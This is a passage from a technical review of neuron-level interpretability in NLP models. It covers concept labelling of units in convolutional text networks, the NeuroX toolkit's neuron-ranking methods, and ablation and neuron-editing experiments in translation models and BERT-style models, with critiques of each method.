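An invented unit shows how much of the replicate score can come from repetition alone. The unit looks at one word at a time, and its activation is 1.0 on "law", 0.9 on "cat" and 0 on every other word. All training sentences have ten words, and both "law" and "cat" are rare. The highest average in the training set is 0.2, from sentences that contain "law" twice, so the unit's range is also 0.2. With "law" as the label, the repeated text averages 1.0 and the replicate selectivity is about 1.0/0.2 = 5. Training sentences with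 one "law" average 0.1, so the inclusion selectivity is about 0.5. The unit and the label are the same in both tests, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how densely "law" fills the text. (Selectivity can exceed 1 because the repeated text isn't in the training set that determines the range.)

The inclusion test is fairer because it uses natural sentences, and the program doesn't use a candidate's average over such sentences to choose the label. Na and colleagues found that inclusion selectivity was clearly higher than random selectivity, which supports the labels better than the larger replicate score does. But the test isn't fully independent, because the sentences with the concept include those that supplied the candidates. If all three concepts are rare phrases, there may be few others. Na and colleagues rejected inclusion selectivity as a way of choosing labels because of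 this same weakness. Testing on sentences that the program had not used to find candidates would remove it.

The results are also averages over all the units in a network. A moderate average could mean that most units have moderately good labels, or that some have excellent labels and others have useless ones.

### From morphemes to phrases

Na and colleagues applied the method to seven networks. For classification, they trained the very deep convolutional network (VDCNN) separately on three tasks: identifying the topic of a news story (AG News), telling positive from negative Yelp reviews, and identifying what kind of thing a DBpedia entry describes, such as a film or a school. They examined four layers of each network, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. For translation, they used four ByteNet networks, one for each dataset pairing English with German, French or Czech. They examined the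 15 layers of each network's encoder, which reads the English text and has 1,024 channels per layer. They left out the decoder because they expected it to be specialised for producing the translation. The examined layers have 64,320 units in total.

Morphemes and single words made up more of the labels in the first layer, and phrases became more common in deeper layers. Na and colleagues compare this with image networks, where early layers respond to colours and textures and later ones to objects. Part of the explanation is that each convolution in the VDCNN covers three neighbouring positions, so an early unit takes input from only a few characters and can't detect a long phrase. The scoring adds to the effect because a unit with a narrow window will usually be more active on the best part of a phrase than on the whole phrase.

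The narrow window also matters when interpreting individual labels. One first-layer unit in a VDCNN has the label "1999, 1969, 1992", and Na and colleagues describe it as detecting years. A unit that responds to the characters "19" would get the same label. Testing the unit on "2004" and "19 people" could show whether it responds to years or to those characters.

In the translation networks, the mix of morphemes, words and phrases changed considerably between the first few layers but hardly at all from the middle of the encoder to the end. Na and colleagues suspected that the middle layers already contained enough information for the task, so they retrained ByteNet from scratch with different numbers of encoder layers on three of the datasets. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. Quality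 changed little with more than six layers and dropped sharply with fewer than four.

The two results fit together well, and labels from one trained network might help researchers choose a smaller design. But the classification into types of label can't capture every change between layers. Its largest category is five-word phrases, and a unit could go from "vote" to a more abstract concept while its label remained a single word. The types of label may therefore stop changing even though later layers still transform the representation.

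Na and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the concepts assigned to each unit were. They represented the concepts using existing word vectors, which are close together for words with similar meanings. In deeper layers, concepts assigned to the same unit were closer together on average, and this held for three sets of vectors. The number of different concepts in a layer also grew with depth.

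Classification networks grouped related concepts more strongly than translation networks did. This makes sense because "striker" and "goalkeeper" both suggest that a news story is about sport, so a classifier can treat them alike, while a translation network must distinguish them to translate each correctly. A unit's label therefore depends on the network's task as well as its training text.

### Frequent concepts and important concepts

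A corpus contains far more words and phrases than a layer has units, so most of them can't have a unit of their own. Some concepts appeared in the labels of many units, others in few or none. Common labels included "vote", "propose" and "environment" in networks trained on European Parliament debates, and "worst", "awful" and "2 stars" in the network for Yelp reviews.

Na and colleagues tested two explanations for this. In the last layer of the AG News network, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training text and 0.492 with its effect on the network's loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. To calculate the effect on loss, they replaced the concept with meaningless characters wherever it occurred:

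$$\mathrm{DEL}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathrm{Occ}_c(s), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(s,y)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct answer for sentence $s$, and $\mathrm{Occ}_c(s)$ is the sentence with concept $c$ replaced. DEL stands for "delta of expected loss". (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but it describes large positive values as a sign of importance, which requires the order shown here.)

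They conclude that networks develop units for concepts that are frequent and for concepts that matter to the task. Both conclusions are plausible, but the two correlations overlap. Replacing a concept changes nothing in sentences that don't contain it, so

$$\mathrm{DEL}(c) = p(c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mathrm{Occ}_c(s), y) - L(s,y) \,\big|\, c \in s\big]$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of sentences with the concept. A word in 10% of sentences that raises the loss by 0.1 when removed has the same DEL, 0.01, as a word in 1% of sentences that raises it by 1.0. Frequency is part of both measures. To find out whether importance has an effect of its own, one would have to compare concepts that are equally frequent.

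Frequent words also have an advantage in the labelling, since a concept becomes a candidate only if it occurs in one of the unit's top 10 sentences. Ten randomly chosen sentences have a 65% chance of including a word that occurs in 10% of all sentences, but only about a 1% chance of including one that occurs in 0.1%. Some of the correlation with frequency therefore probably comes from how the program collects candidates, although top sentences aren't a random sample and a candidate still has to score higher than the others when repeated.

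### What it takes to count as interpretable

In an appendix, Na and colleagues report that more than 90% of units are interpretable, in every layer and on every dataset. This would be a remarkable result if "interpretable" meant that each unit had one nameable concept, but their criterion is much weaker. A unit counts as interpretable if at least one of its $N$ repeated candidates activates it more than any training sentence does:

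$$\max_{s \in S} a_u(s) \;<\; \max_{i=1,\dots,N} a_u(r_i)$$

The idea is that a unit responding to one concept should be most active on text that contains only that concept. If a varied sentence activates it more, a single concept doesn't explain its activation.

The invented unit that responds to "law" and "cat" passes easily, even though the two words are unrelated in meaning. Its activation averages 0.2 on its best training sentence, which contains "law" twice in ten words, and 1.0 on "law" repeated. The label may also omit "cat". A ten-word sentence with "cat" twice averages only 0.18, so sentences with "law" twice can fill the top 10, and "cat" then never becomes a candidate.

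In fact, almost any unit that looks at one word at a time will pass, whatever it responds to. If $x_i$ is the unit's activation on the $i$-th word of a sentence with $n$ words, then

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;\le\; \max_i x_i$$

Even a unit with random weights would pass this test. The candidates include the word with the highest activation in the unit's top sentence, and repeating that word gives an average activation of $\max_i x_i$. The sentence's own average is lower than this unless the unit is equally active on every word, so the unit fails only in that case.

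This argument doesn't apply to deeper units, which respond to combinations of words. But the candidates also include whole sentences. If a unit's top sentence happens to have the average length, the program doesn't need to repeat it, so its activation as a candidate equals the training maximum. The unit then passes if any other candidate activates it slightly more. Labelling an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the 90% comes from training.

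The units that fail to match a phrase vary. In one translation network, for example, the sentences that most activate unit 001 have many commas, and those for unit 260 show no pattern. Na and colleagues suggest that some of these may be dead units, which aren't sensitive to any concept.

Exceeding the training maximum is also weak evidence because meaningless text can do it. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied simpler networks with one convolutional layer and whole words as input. A filter's activation on a three-word phrase in these networks is the sum of three scores, one for each word in its position. For one filter in a network trained on electronics reviews, the highest-scoring phrase in the corpus was "still working perfect", with an activation of 6.42. Combining the highest-scoring word for each position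 gives "saves delight invaluable", with an activation of 9.0.

Averaged over all the filters in that network, the best natural phrase scored 30% less than the best possible combination of words. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word can keep a high score in a slot if it rarely occurs next to other high-scoring words, because training then doesn't correct the score. They add that inserting these rare combinations into a text could cause a classifier to make mistakes.

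### Filters with several meanings

In the same study, Jacovi and colleagues found units with several meanings in real text networks. For each filter, they set a threshold above which its activation usually agreed with the network's prediction, and they kept all the phrases above it, not only those with the highest activations. They then grouped these phrases by how much each of the three words contributed.

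For one filter in a network trained on Yelp reviews, this split the phrases into two groups, containing 83% and 17% of them. The larger group contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", in which the last word usually contributes most. Phrases in the smaller group begin with "go wrong", followed by almost anything, and the first two words contribute most. These phrases are usually praise too, because "go wrong" in Yelp reviews usually comes from "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong".

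This filter could have one meaning or two, depending on how broad a concept may be. The two groups share no words or grammar, but both are signs of a positive review, which is what the network has to recognise. Such a link would be much harder to find between "law" and "cat". A label with examples from both groups would describe the filter better than either group alone.

Na and colleagues' method keeps three candidate concepts for each label, so a label can include concepts from different groups. But the method doesn't check whether the concepts belong together, and a dominant group can fill all three places. The selectivity test doesn't reveal either problem. If the label of a hypothetical unit that responds to both "law" and "cat" contains both words, sentences with either word go into the same average, and the unit gets an inclusion selectivity of nearly 0.5, much as if it had a single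 meaning. If the label contains only "law", the rare sentences about cats hardly raise the average for text without the concept.

A better test of whether a unit has several meanings would be to look at sentences that activate it above a threshold but contain none of its concepts. For the invented unit labelled "law", all of these sentences would be about cats.

### Units that respond to repetition

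Sajjad and colleagues object that the repeated text is often ungrammatical. They warn that the method may pick out units with some arbitrary behaviour, such as responding to repetition itself, rather than units that respond to the concept. A unit that responds to repetition would be highly active on every candidate, so small differences would decide which three became its label. It would probably also count as interpretable, since natural sentences contain much less repetition.

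Later research found units of this kind in transformers. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, let four language models generate text until each had produced 1,000 texts in which the model got stuck repeating itself. For each MLP neuron $n$, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens after the start of the repetition, $\bar a_n$, with the average over the 30 tokens before it, $a_n$. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

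$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n - a_n$$

Only a few neurons had a very high $\Delta_n$. In Gemma-2B, the activations of the top four kept rising as the repetition continued. Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, more than zeroing randomly chosen neurons did. These neurons respond to copying regardless of the text being copied, so a label based on the repeated words would be meaningless.

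Hiraoka and Inui didn't test convolutional networks, where repetition may be harder to detect. A unit can detect repetition only if its window covers at least parts of two copies. "Law law" takes up only seven characters, but two copies of a five-word phrase can easily take up 50. Units in early layers could therefore respond only to the repetition of very short candidates. Deeper units have wider windows, and their labels also contain more phrases.

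The results from Na and colleagues partly answer the objection. Neither the one instance set nor the inclusion set depends on repetition, yet both gave higher selectivity than random sentences, which would be hard to explain if the units responded only to repetition. The objection may still apply to individual units, because the published figures are averages. This would be easy to check. A unit that responds to repetition should activate almost equally on all of its repeated candidates, including words such as "the" and "of", while a unit that responds to a real concept should activate on only a few of them.

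A simpler remedy, which the paper's comparison suggests, would be to rank the candidates on repeated text and then discard any with low inclusion selectivity. This would combine a score that isn't biased towards long phrases with evidence from natural sentences. Rare phrases would still be a problem because there are few sentences to test them on.

### Selective units and the network's performance

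All of these tests concern the text a unit responds to. DEL measures an effect on the network's predictions, but it changes the input and leaves every unit switched on. It can show that the word "striker" matters for recognising sports news, for example, but not that the network relies on the units with "striker" in their labels to do so.

Na and colleagues took the idea for their selectivity measure from a study of image networks that raises exactly this problem. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit favours one class of images, such as dogs:

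$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. The result is 0 for a unit that is equally active on all classes and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. They then ablated units one at a time to measure each one's importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

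A reply in the same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation (2018)*, argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing one selective unit can greatly lower accuracy on a few classes while hardly changing the total. The same would be true of text. If 1% of sentences are about law, and removing a "law" unit lowers accuracy on them by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The reply also finds that selectivity predicts a unit's importance for particular classes reasonably well.

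Removing units from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn selective units, and that learning them can make a network worse. These studies measured selectivity for classes, and a class such as "dog" is much broader than most of the words and phrases in the labels of Na and colleagues. For the text networks, the equivalent experiment would be to switch off unit 108 and compare the translations of sentences about law with those of other sentences.

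## Ranking neurons for linguistic properties with NeuroX

NeuroX is an open-source toolkit that ranks the neurons of a language network by how closely they relate to a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a verb. It usually starts from an annotated concept and looks for the matching units, the reverse of Na and colleagues' program. Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2019) presented the first version, a graphical program from the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT. Users could rank neurons, colour a text by their activations, and see how the network's translations changed when they switched neurons off or overwrote their values.

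NeuroX has two main ranking methods. Linguistic correlation analysis ranks neurons by the weights of a classifier trained on annotated words. Cross-model correlation analysis needs no annotation and ranks a neuron highly if separately trained networks contain a similar one.

### From classifier weights to a ranking

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied both methods to LSTM networks, some trained to translate and others to predict the next word. One network translated United Nations documents from English to French. Its encoder, which reads the English text in both directions, has 2,000 neurons. To study parts of speech, the researchers ran 20,000 sentences through the encoder, recorded every neuron's activation on every word, and used an automatic tagger to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then trained a logistic regression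 to predict the tag from the activations:

$$P(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of activations on word $i$, and $\theta_l$ contains one weight per neuron for tag $l$. Training minimises the elastic-net loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The first two terms work as in the classifier used to find the sentiment unit, where the L1 penalty left most weights at exactly zero. The L2 term sums the squared weights, which penalizes one large weight more than several moderate ones, so it spreads the weight over neurons that carry the same information.

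Suppose that three neurons have activations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on verbs, and the classifier needs a weighted sum of 2. The cheapest weights under each penalty are:

| Penalty | Neuron at 0.8 | Neuron at 0.7 | Neuron at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 only | 1.40 | 1.23 | 0.18 |
| L1 and L2, equally strong | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0 |

L1 alone gives the second neuron no weight, although it is nearly as good as the first, while L2 alone gives some weight even to the weak neuron. The elastic net keeps the two useful neurons and drops the weak one. Dalvi and colleagues chose it for this reason, as they expected some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

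They tested several penalty strengths on English part-of-speech tagging. Without a penalty, accuracy was 94.01%. An L1 strength of 0.001 lowered it to 82.80%, while the same L2 strength lowered it only to 93.71%. They chose 0.00001 for both the L1 and L2 penalties, which gave 93.40%, and used this setting for all their experiments.

An algorithm then turns the weights into a ranking:

1. For each tag, it sorts the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
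2. It starts with a small percentage $p$. For each tag, it takes the top neurons that together account for $p$ percent of that tag's total absolute weight.
3. It adds these neurons to the ranking, leaving out any that are already there.
4. It raises $p$ and repeats the last two steps until $p$ reaches 100.

For example, take four neurons and two tags:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
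|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | −3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −6 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

The absolute weights add up to 10 for each tag. When $p$ is low, A alone makes up the required share of the weight for nouns, and C does for verbs, so both enter the ranking together. B enters once $p$ passes 50, because A has only half of the weight for nouns, and D enters once $p$ passes 60. Each tag's best neurons therefore rank near the top, even if the tag is rare.

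The algorithm ignores the sign of a weight, so C ranks first for verbs even though its weight is negative and a high activation is evidence against a verb. A neuron near the top of the list for verbs may therefore be most active on words that aren't verbs, and one has to look at its activations before labelling it. Dalvi and colleagues picked out one English neuron that is strongly positive on "Supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated", so it separates two verb forms.

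### What remains when most neurons are removed

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the neurons at the top or the bottom of the list. In one version of the test, they set all the other activations to zero and left the trained classifier as it was. In the other, they trained a new classifier on the neurons they had kept. With all 2,000 neurons, the classifier tagged 93.5% of English words correctly. The accuracies with fewer neurons, in percent, were:

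| Neurons kept | Top, others masked | Bottom, others masked | Top, retrained | Bottom, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| 15% | 78.3 | 17.9 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| 20% | 84.1 | 21.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The 54-point gap between the top and bottom 10% in the masked results is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears, because the ranking comes from the weights of the same classifier. The classifier gave the bottom neurons almost no weight, so it is bound to do badly when it has only those neurons. It scored 15.8% with them, barely above the 14.3% it scored in the penalty experiment when the penalty was so strong that it had presumably erased every weight.

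Retraining shrinks the gap to 8.5 points. The 200 or so lowest-ranked neurons contain enough information to tag about four words in five correctly, although the original classifier hardly used them. Information about parts of speech is therefore spread widely through the encoder, though the top neurons contain more of it or contain it in a more accessible form. Donnelly and Roegiest found the same kind of redundancy around the sentiment unit. A neuron's rank reflects how useful it was to one classifier that also had access to all the other neurons, so a low-ranked neuron may still contain the information.

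A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, ignoring the rest of the sentence, scores 91.6% on English. The full classifier beats this by only 1.9 points, and every reduced set in the table, including the retrained top 20%, scores below the baseline. A classifier could reach such scores just by identifying the word. Accuracy on words that can take several tags, such as "supports" or "May", would be a better measure of whether the neurons represent grammar in context.

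The evidence is stronger for semantic tags, which mark categories such as locations, events and months. The baseline scores 84.2%, a classifier using all neurons scores 90.1%, and even one retrained on only the top 10% of neurons scores 85.6%. The evidence is weaker for French. Dalvi and colleagues mention that the classifier fails to beat the baseline for French parts of speech in the language model. They don't mention that it also fails for French word forms in the translation network, where it scores 88.0% and the baseline scores 89.5%.

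After retraining, the gap between the top and bottom 10% of neurons averages 12.8 points in the translation networks and 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation networks distribute information more evenly. They also warn that the difference could arise because the translation encoders process text in both directions and the language models in only one. The language-model average also depends heavily on one task, German part-of-speech tagging, where the gap is 45.5 points. Without that task, the average falls to about 19.

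### The month and negation neurons

The toolkit can also list the words on which a neuron is most active. Dalvi and colleagues print the top ten for three neurons in the English-to-French network:

| Neuron | Label | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | month | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960 | negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
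| 1590 | number | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

The labels are mostly convincing, and assigning them doesn't require reading hundreds of contexts. The month list contains nine months, but "presidential" is in sixth place, ahead of "April" and "May". The encoder uses context from both directions, so the activation on "presidential" might reflect a nearby date, as in "the presidential election of October". On the negation list, "or" and "whether" may belong because they often occur in "whether or not", but "appeal" has no obvious connection to negation. The lists omit the surrounding sentences, so readers can't tell whether these words activate the neurons everywhere or only in certain contexts.

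The month neuron could also respond moderately to days of the week or to years without any of them appearing in the list. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023), which presents a later version of the toolkit, includes word lists for transformers with similar misfits. An XLNet neuron labelled as responding to verbs like "achieves" is also highly active on "installments", and a gerund neuron in RoBERTa is highly active on "bonuses" as well as "turning". The XLNet neuron may respond partly to a final "s", which a part-of-speech label would not show.

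Dalvi and colleagues estimated how widely a property is spread across neurons by counting the top neurons that together hold 25% of the weight for its tag. Months needed a couple of neurons, adverbs such as "where" and "why" needed fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. They interpret this as a difference between closed classes, which have a fixed set of members, and open classes, which take in new words. The pattern may also partly reflect the classifier's task, since it has to recognise only twelve months but thousands of nouns.

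Some neurons ranked highly for several related tags. All adjective forms shared some top neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also had neurons of their own. In the French data, several neurons for particular future-tense forms, such as the third person singular, corresponded to a single future-tense neuron in the coarser tag set. A neuron's label can therefore be broad or narrow depending on which tags the annotators used.

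### Neurons that several translation models share

Linguistic correlation analysis finds only properties that somebody has annotated, and a network may not need those properties for its own task. Cross-model correlation analysis avoids annotation by assuming that separately trained networks will each develop the neurons that matter most. Dalvi and colleagues trained three networks for each language pair on different thirds of the data, from different random starting points. They ran all three on the same words and scored each neuron by its best match in another network:

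$$\mathrm{score}(u_{i,j}) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} \rho(u_{i,j},\, u_{i',j'})$$

Here $u_{i,j}$ stands for the activations of neuron $j$ in network $i$ over all the words, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. To test the ranking, the researchers zeroed neurons in the translation network itself and measured the drop in BLEU. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by about 0.5.

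Ablating neurons in ranked order and measuring the drop in translation scores is a much stricter test than masking a classifier's inputs, because the ranking isn't derived from those scores. Rankings based on a single network, such as by the variance of each neuron's activation, shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with this ranking, and ablating neurons in their order lowered translation scores less.

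Ablating neurons in the order given by linguistic correlation analysis did less damage than starting from the top of the cross-model list, but more than starting from the bottom. Neurons useful for predicting parts of speech therefore matter somewhat for translation, but the best predictors aren't the neurons the network depends on most.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, studied the method in more detail. They trained 18 networks, three for each of five target languages and three that simply copied English, and examined the 500 neurons in the top layer of each encoder. Their score, MaxCorr, uses the absolute value of the correlation:

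$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(u_{i,j}) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} |\rho(u_{i,j},\, u_{i',j'})|$$

The absolute value matters because the sign of a neuron can be arbitrary. Donnelly and Roegiest's copy of the sentiment unit had the opposite sign to the original, so the two would have a strong negative correlation. Without the absolute value, this match would not count towards the score.

A variant, MinCorr, takes a neuron's best match in each of the other networks and uses the lowest of these values. A neuron with best matches of 0.95 in one network and 0.2 in another scores 0.95 on MaxCorr and 0.2 on MinCorr. A neuron with 0.7 in both scores 0.7 on either measure, so MinCorr ranks it above the first. Bau and colleagues found that zeroing the top 50 neurons (10% of this layer) under either score lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 for the bottom 50.

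Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. In one English-to-Spanish network, position explained at least 63% of the variance in activation for eight of the ten neurons ranked highest by MinCorr. Among the top ten by MaxCorr, position explained at least 77% for three neurons, and the identity of the word explained at least 87% for three others. Neither explained more than 30% for the remaining four. A high score indicates that a neuron is important, but finding out what it responds to requires separate analysis.

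Zeroing a position neuron may also exaggerate its importance. One such neuron in Dalvi and colleagues' networks is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero effectively marks every word as being in the middle rather than removing the position information, and this misleading signal may cause some of the loss in BLEU points.

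Comparing networks can also show why a neuron develops. Bau and colleagues found their tense neuron in an English-to-Arabic network. Its activation was positive on the present tense and negative on the past, even for the irregular "held", but it was also weakly positive on some nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". The highest absolute correlation between this neuron and any neuron in the three networks for each language was 0.69 for French, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.50 for Russian. In the three networks that only copied English, the highest was 0.33, although the best match in two of the nine French, Spanish and Russian networks was lower than that. Translating a sentence into these languages usually requires the network to represent tense, which copying doesn't.

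Because the method needs no annotation, it can find neurons that nobody would have thought to look for. One neuron was strongly active on numbers at the start of a sentence, but not on numbers elsewhere or on other words at the start. It probably detects numbered list items, which are common in UN documents.

### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues also tried to change particular properties of a translation by overwriting neurons. For each property, they looked for neurons in the encoder whose activation on an English word predicted the property of the matching word in the translation. They then translated the sentence again with the activation on that English word set to

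$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation for the original property and $\mu_2$ its average for the desired one. If a tense neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense verbs, then $\beta = -1$ moves it from the average for the past to the average for the present. At $\beta = -2$ it goes well past that, to 1.0. The change counted as a success if the matching word in the new translation had the desired property. The best success rates for English to Spanish were:

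| Change | Neurons overwritten | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The tense result is impressive for a single neuron among 500, and at the best setting the translations lost only about 2 BLEU points. In most of the failures, the verb lost its tense rather than keeping the original one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 85 stayed in the past and 311 no longer matched any word with a tense. Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, 256 stayed in the present and 1,363 lost their tense. Changing the neuron therefore removes the original tense more reliably than it produces a particular new one. Bau and colleagues don't report the effect of overwriting randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts, which would be needed to show how specific the result is.

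They suspect that number and gender were harder to change because more neurons represent them. Spanish grammar may also explain the difficulty with gender, because most nouns have a fixed gender. The network translated "the interested parties" with the feminine noun *partes*. Making it masculine required a different noun, and the changed translation used *partidos*, which usually means political parties. A low success rate might therefore mean that no suitable word was available, even if the neurons represent gender.

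Setting a neuron to an extreme value can ruin the translation. As Bau and colleagues raised the value of a neuron associated with grammatical number, the translation of "the interested parties" became singular, as intended, but at the highest settings it turned into *Gran útil*, roughly "great useful". Some of their tense examples used modification values of 10, −20 and even −50. An LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, so if these values are activations, as the protocol defines them, the network would never produce them by itself. These examples show that the neuron can influence tense, but they are weak evidence about its role in ordinary translation.

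### BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues extended linguistic correlation analysis to models trained on general text in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They compared BERT with XLNet, a transformer of the same size that learns to predict words in varying orders, and with two versions of ELMo, an earlier model. The original is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer equivalent. They joined the outputs of all layers into one vector instead of studying each layer separately. For BERT and XLNet, this vector has 9,984 neurons.

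They also automated the choice of penalty strengths, which had previously been manual. For each pair $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$, they computed

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the accuracies with only the top and bottom 20% of neurons left unmasked, respectively, $A_z$ is the accuracy without a penalty, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with the penalty being tested. The best setting gives a large accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons while reducing the classifier's overall accuracy little.

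The search favours a large gap between top and bottom neurons, so finding such a gap afterwards is weak evidence for the ranking. The comparison with random neurons is more useful because the formula doesn't include them. The ranking clearly matters for parts of speech in BERT, where the top 20% of neurons scored 90.2% with the rest masked and a random 20% scored 28.5%. It makes little difference for CCG supertagging, which tags each word by how it combines with the words around it, where the scores were 75.1% and 71.1%.

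Durrani and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons on which a retrained classifier came within about half a percentage point of the one trained on all neurons. The other two tasks were semantic tagging and chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
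| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

With 400 neurons, the classifier for BERT reached 95.9% on parts of speech, compared with 96.0% with all 9,984. Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax needs more neurons than the properties of single words. Chunking supports their explanation, because it needs far more neurons than parts of speech even though it has 22 tags and parts of speech has 44. The number of tags could still explain some of the difference between parts of speech and CCG, which has 1,272.

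These sets are sufficient for the classifier, but other sets may be too. In the earlier translation network, retraining the classifier on the lowest-ranked 10% of neurons raised its accuracy from 15.8% to 80.6%. Retraining on 400 random neurons from BERT would show how much of the 95.9% accuracy depends on the ranking, but the paper reports results for random neurons only with the masked classifier.

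To check that the classifiers weren't just memorising words, Durrani and colleagues used control tasks. They gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever it occurred, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between real and control accuracy "selectivity", which is unrelated to how selectively a single unit responds. For parts of speech in BERT, the difference was 14.5 points with all neurons and 31.7 with the top 400. The full classifier learned the random tags with nearly 82% accuracy, and the smaller one with about 64%. The smaller classifier has less capacity to memorise, but this would be true of almost any set of 400 neurons, so the result doesn't show that these 400 are special.

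In XLNet and T-ELMo, most of the top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags were in lower layers, and higher layers became more important for syntax. BERT's top neurons came from every layer. Comparing weights across layers requires care because a neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs strikingly between layers and recommend rescaling all neurons before training the probe.

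XLNet also used fewer neurons per tag than the other models, though about as many in total. For example, if 400 neurons covered 44 tags, each tag would have about nine neurons with no sharing, or about 27 if every neuron served three tags. Durrani and colleagues conclude that XLNet's neurons are more exclusive to one property, while those in BERT and the ELMo models are more often shared. A label such as "adjective neuron" is therefore more likely to be complete in XLNet than in BERT, at least among the tags they tested.

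### The toolkit today

The 2023 version of NeuroX is a Python library that works with any Hugging Face transformer. Dalvi and colleagues added several ranking methods from other groups, including ones that train no classifier, and tools for comparing their results. Users without annotated text can label words with a simple rule, such as marking every word that ends in "ing". This makes it easy to search for a new concept, but the "ing" rule also marks "king" and "thing", so the neurons found with it may respond to spelling. Dalvi and colleagues caution that most of the methods measure correlation and may not reflect what a model uses to make its predictions.

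Development seems to have stopped soon afterwards. Good First Issue's *fdalvi/NeuroX* listing, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 4 October 2023. PyPI's *NeuroX Toolkit* page still offers version 1.0.9 and lists control tasks as a planned feature, although the 2023 paper describes a module for them. The package appears to be little used through PyPI, with 28 downloads in a month according to Ecosyste.ms' *neurox* page. The publications on QCRI's *What is NeuroX?* page run to 2025, but most of the recent ones study concepts in whole representations instead of single neurons. One of these projects produced a collection of about 39,000 concepts from several transformers, labelled by ChatGPT.

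## When neuron rankings disagree

Different ranking methods can select quite different neurons for the same property. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three methods and found that the neurons that best predict a property are often not the ones that most affect the model's output. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods by how many of their top neurons they share. Some very different methods shared up to 66% of their top neurons, while one method shared few with any other.

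### Three ways to rank neurons

Antverg and Belinkov adapted their linear ranking from linguistic correlation analysis, the elastic-net method in NeuroX, with one change. They found that the original algorithm gave every label an equal share of the top places, even if one label had ten important neurons and another had two, so they sorted the neurons by their average absolute weight over all labels instead.

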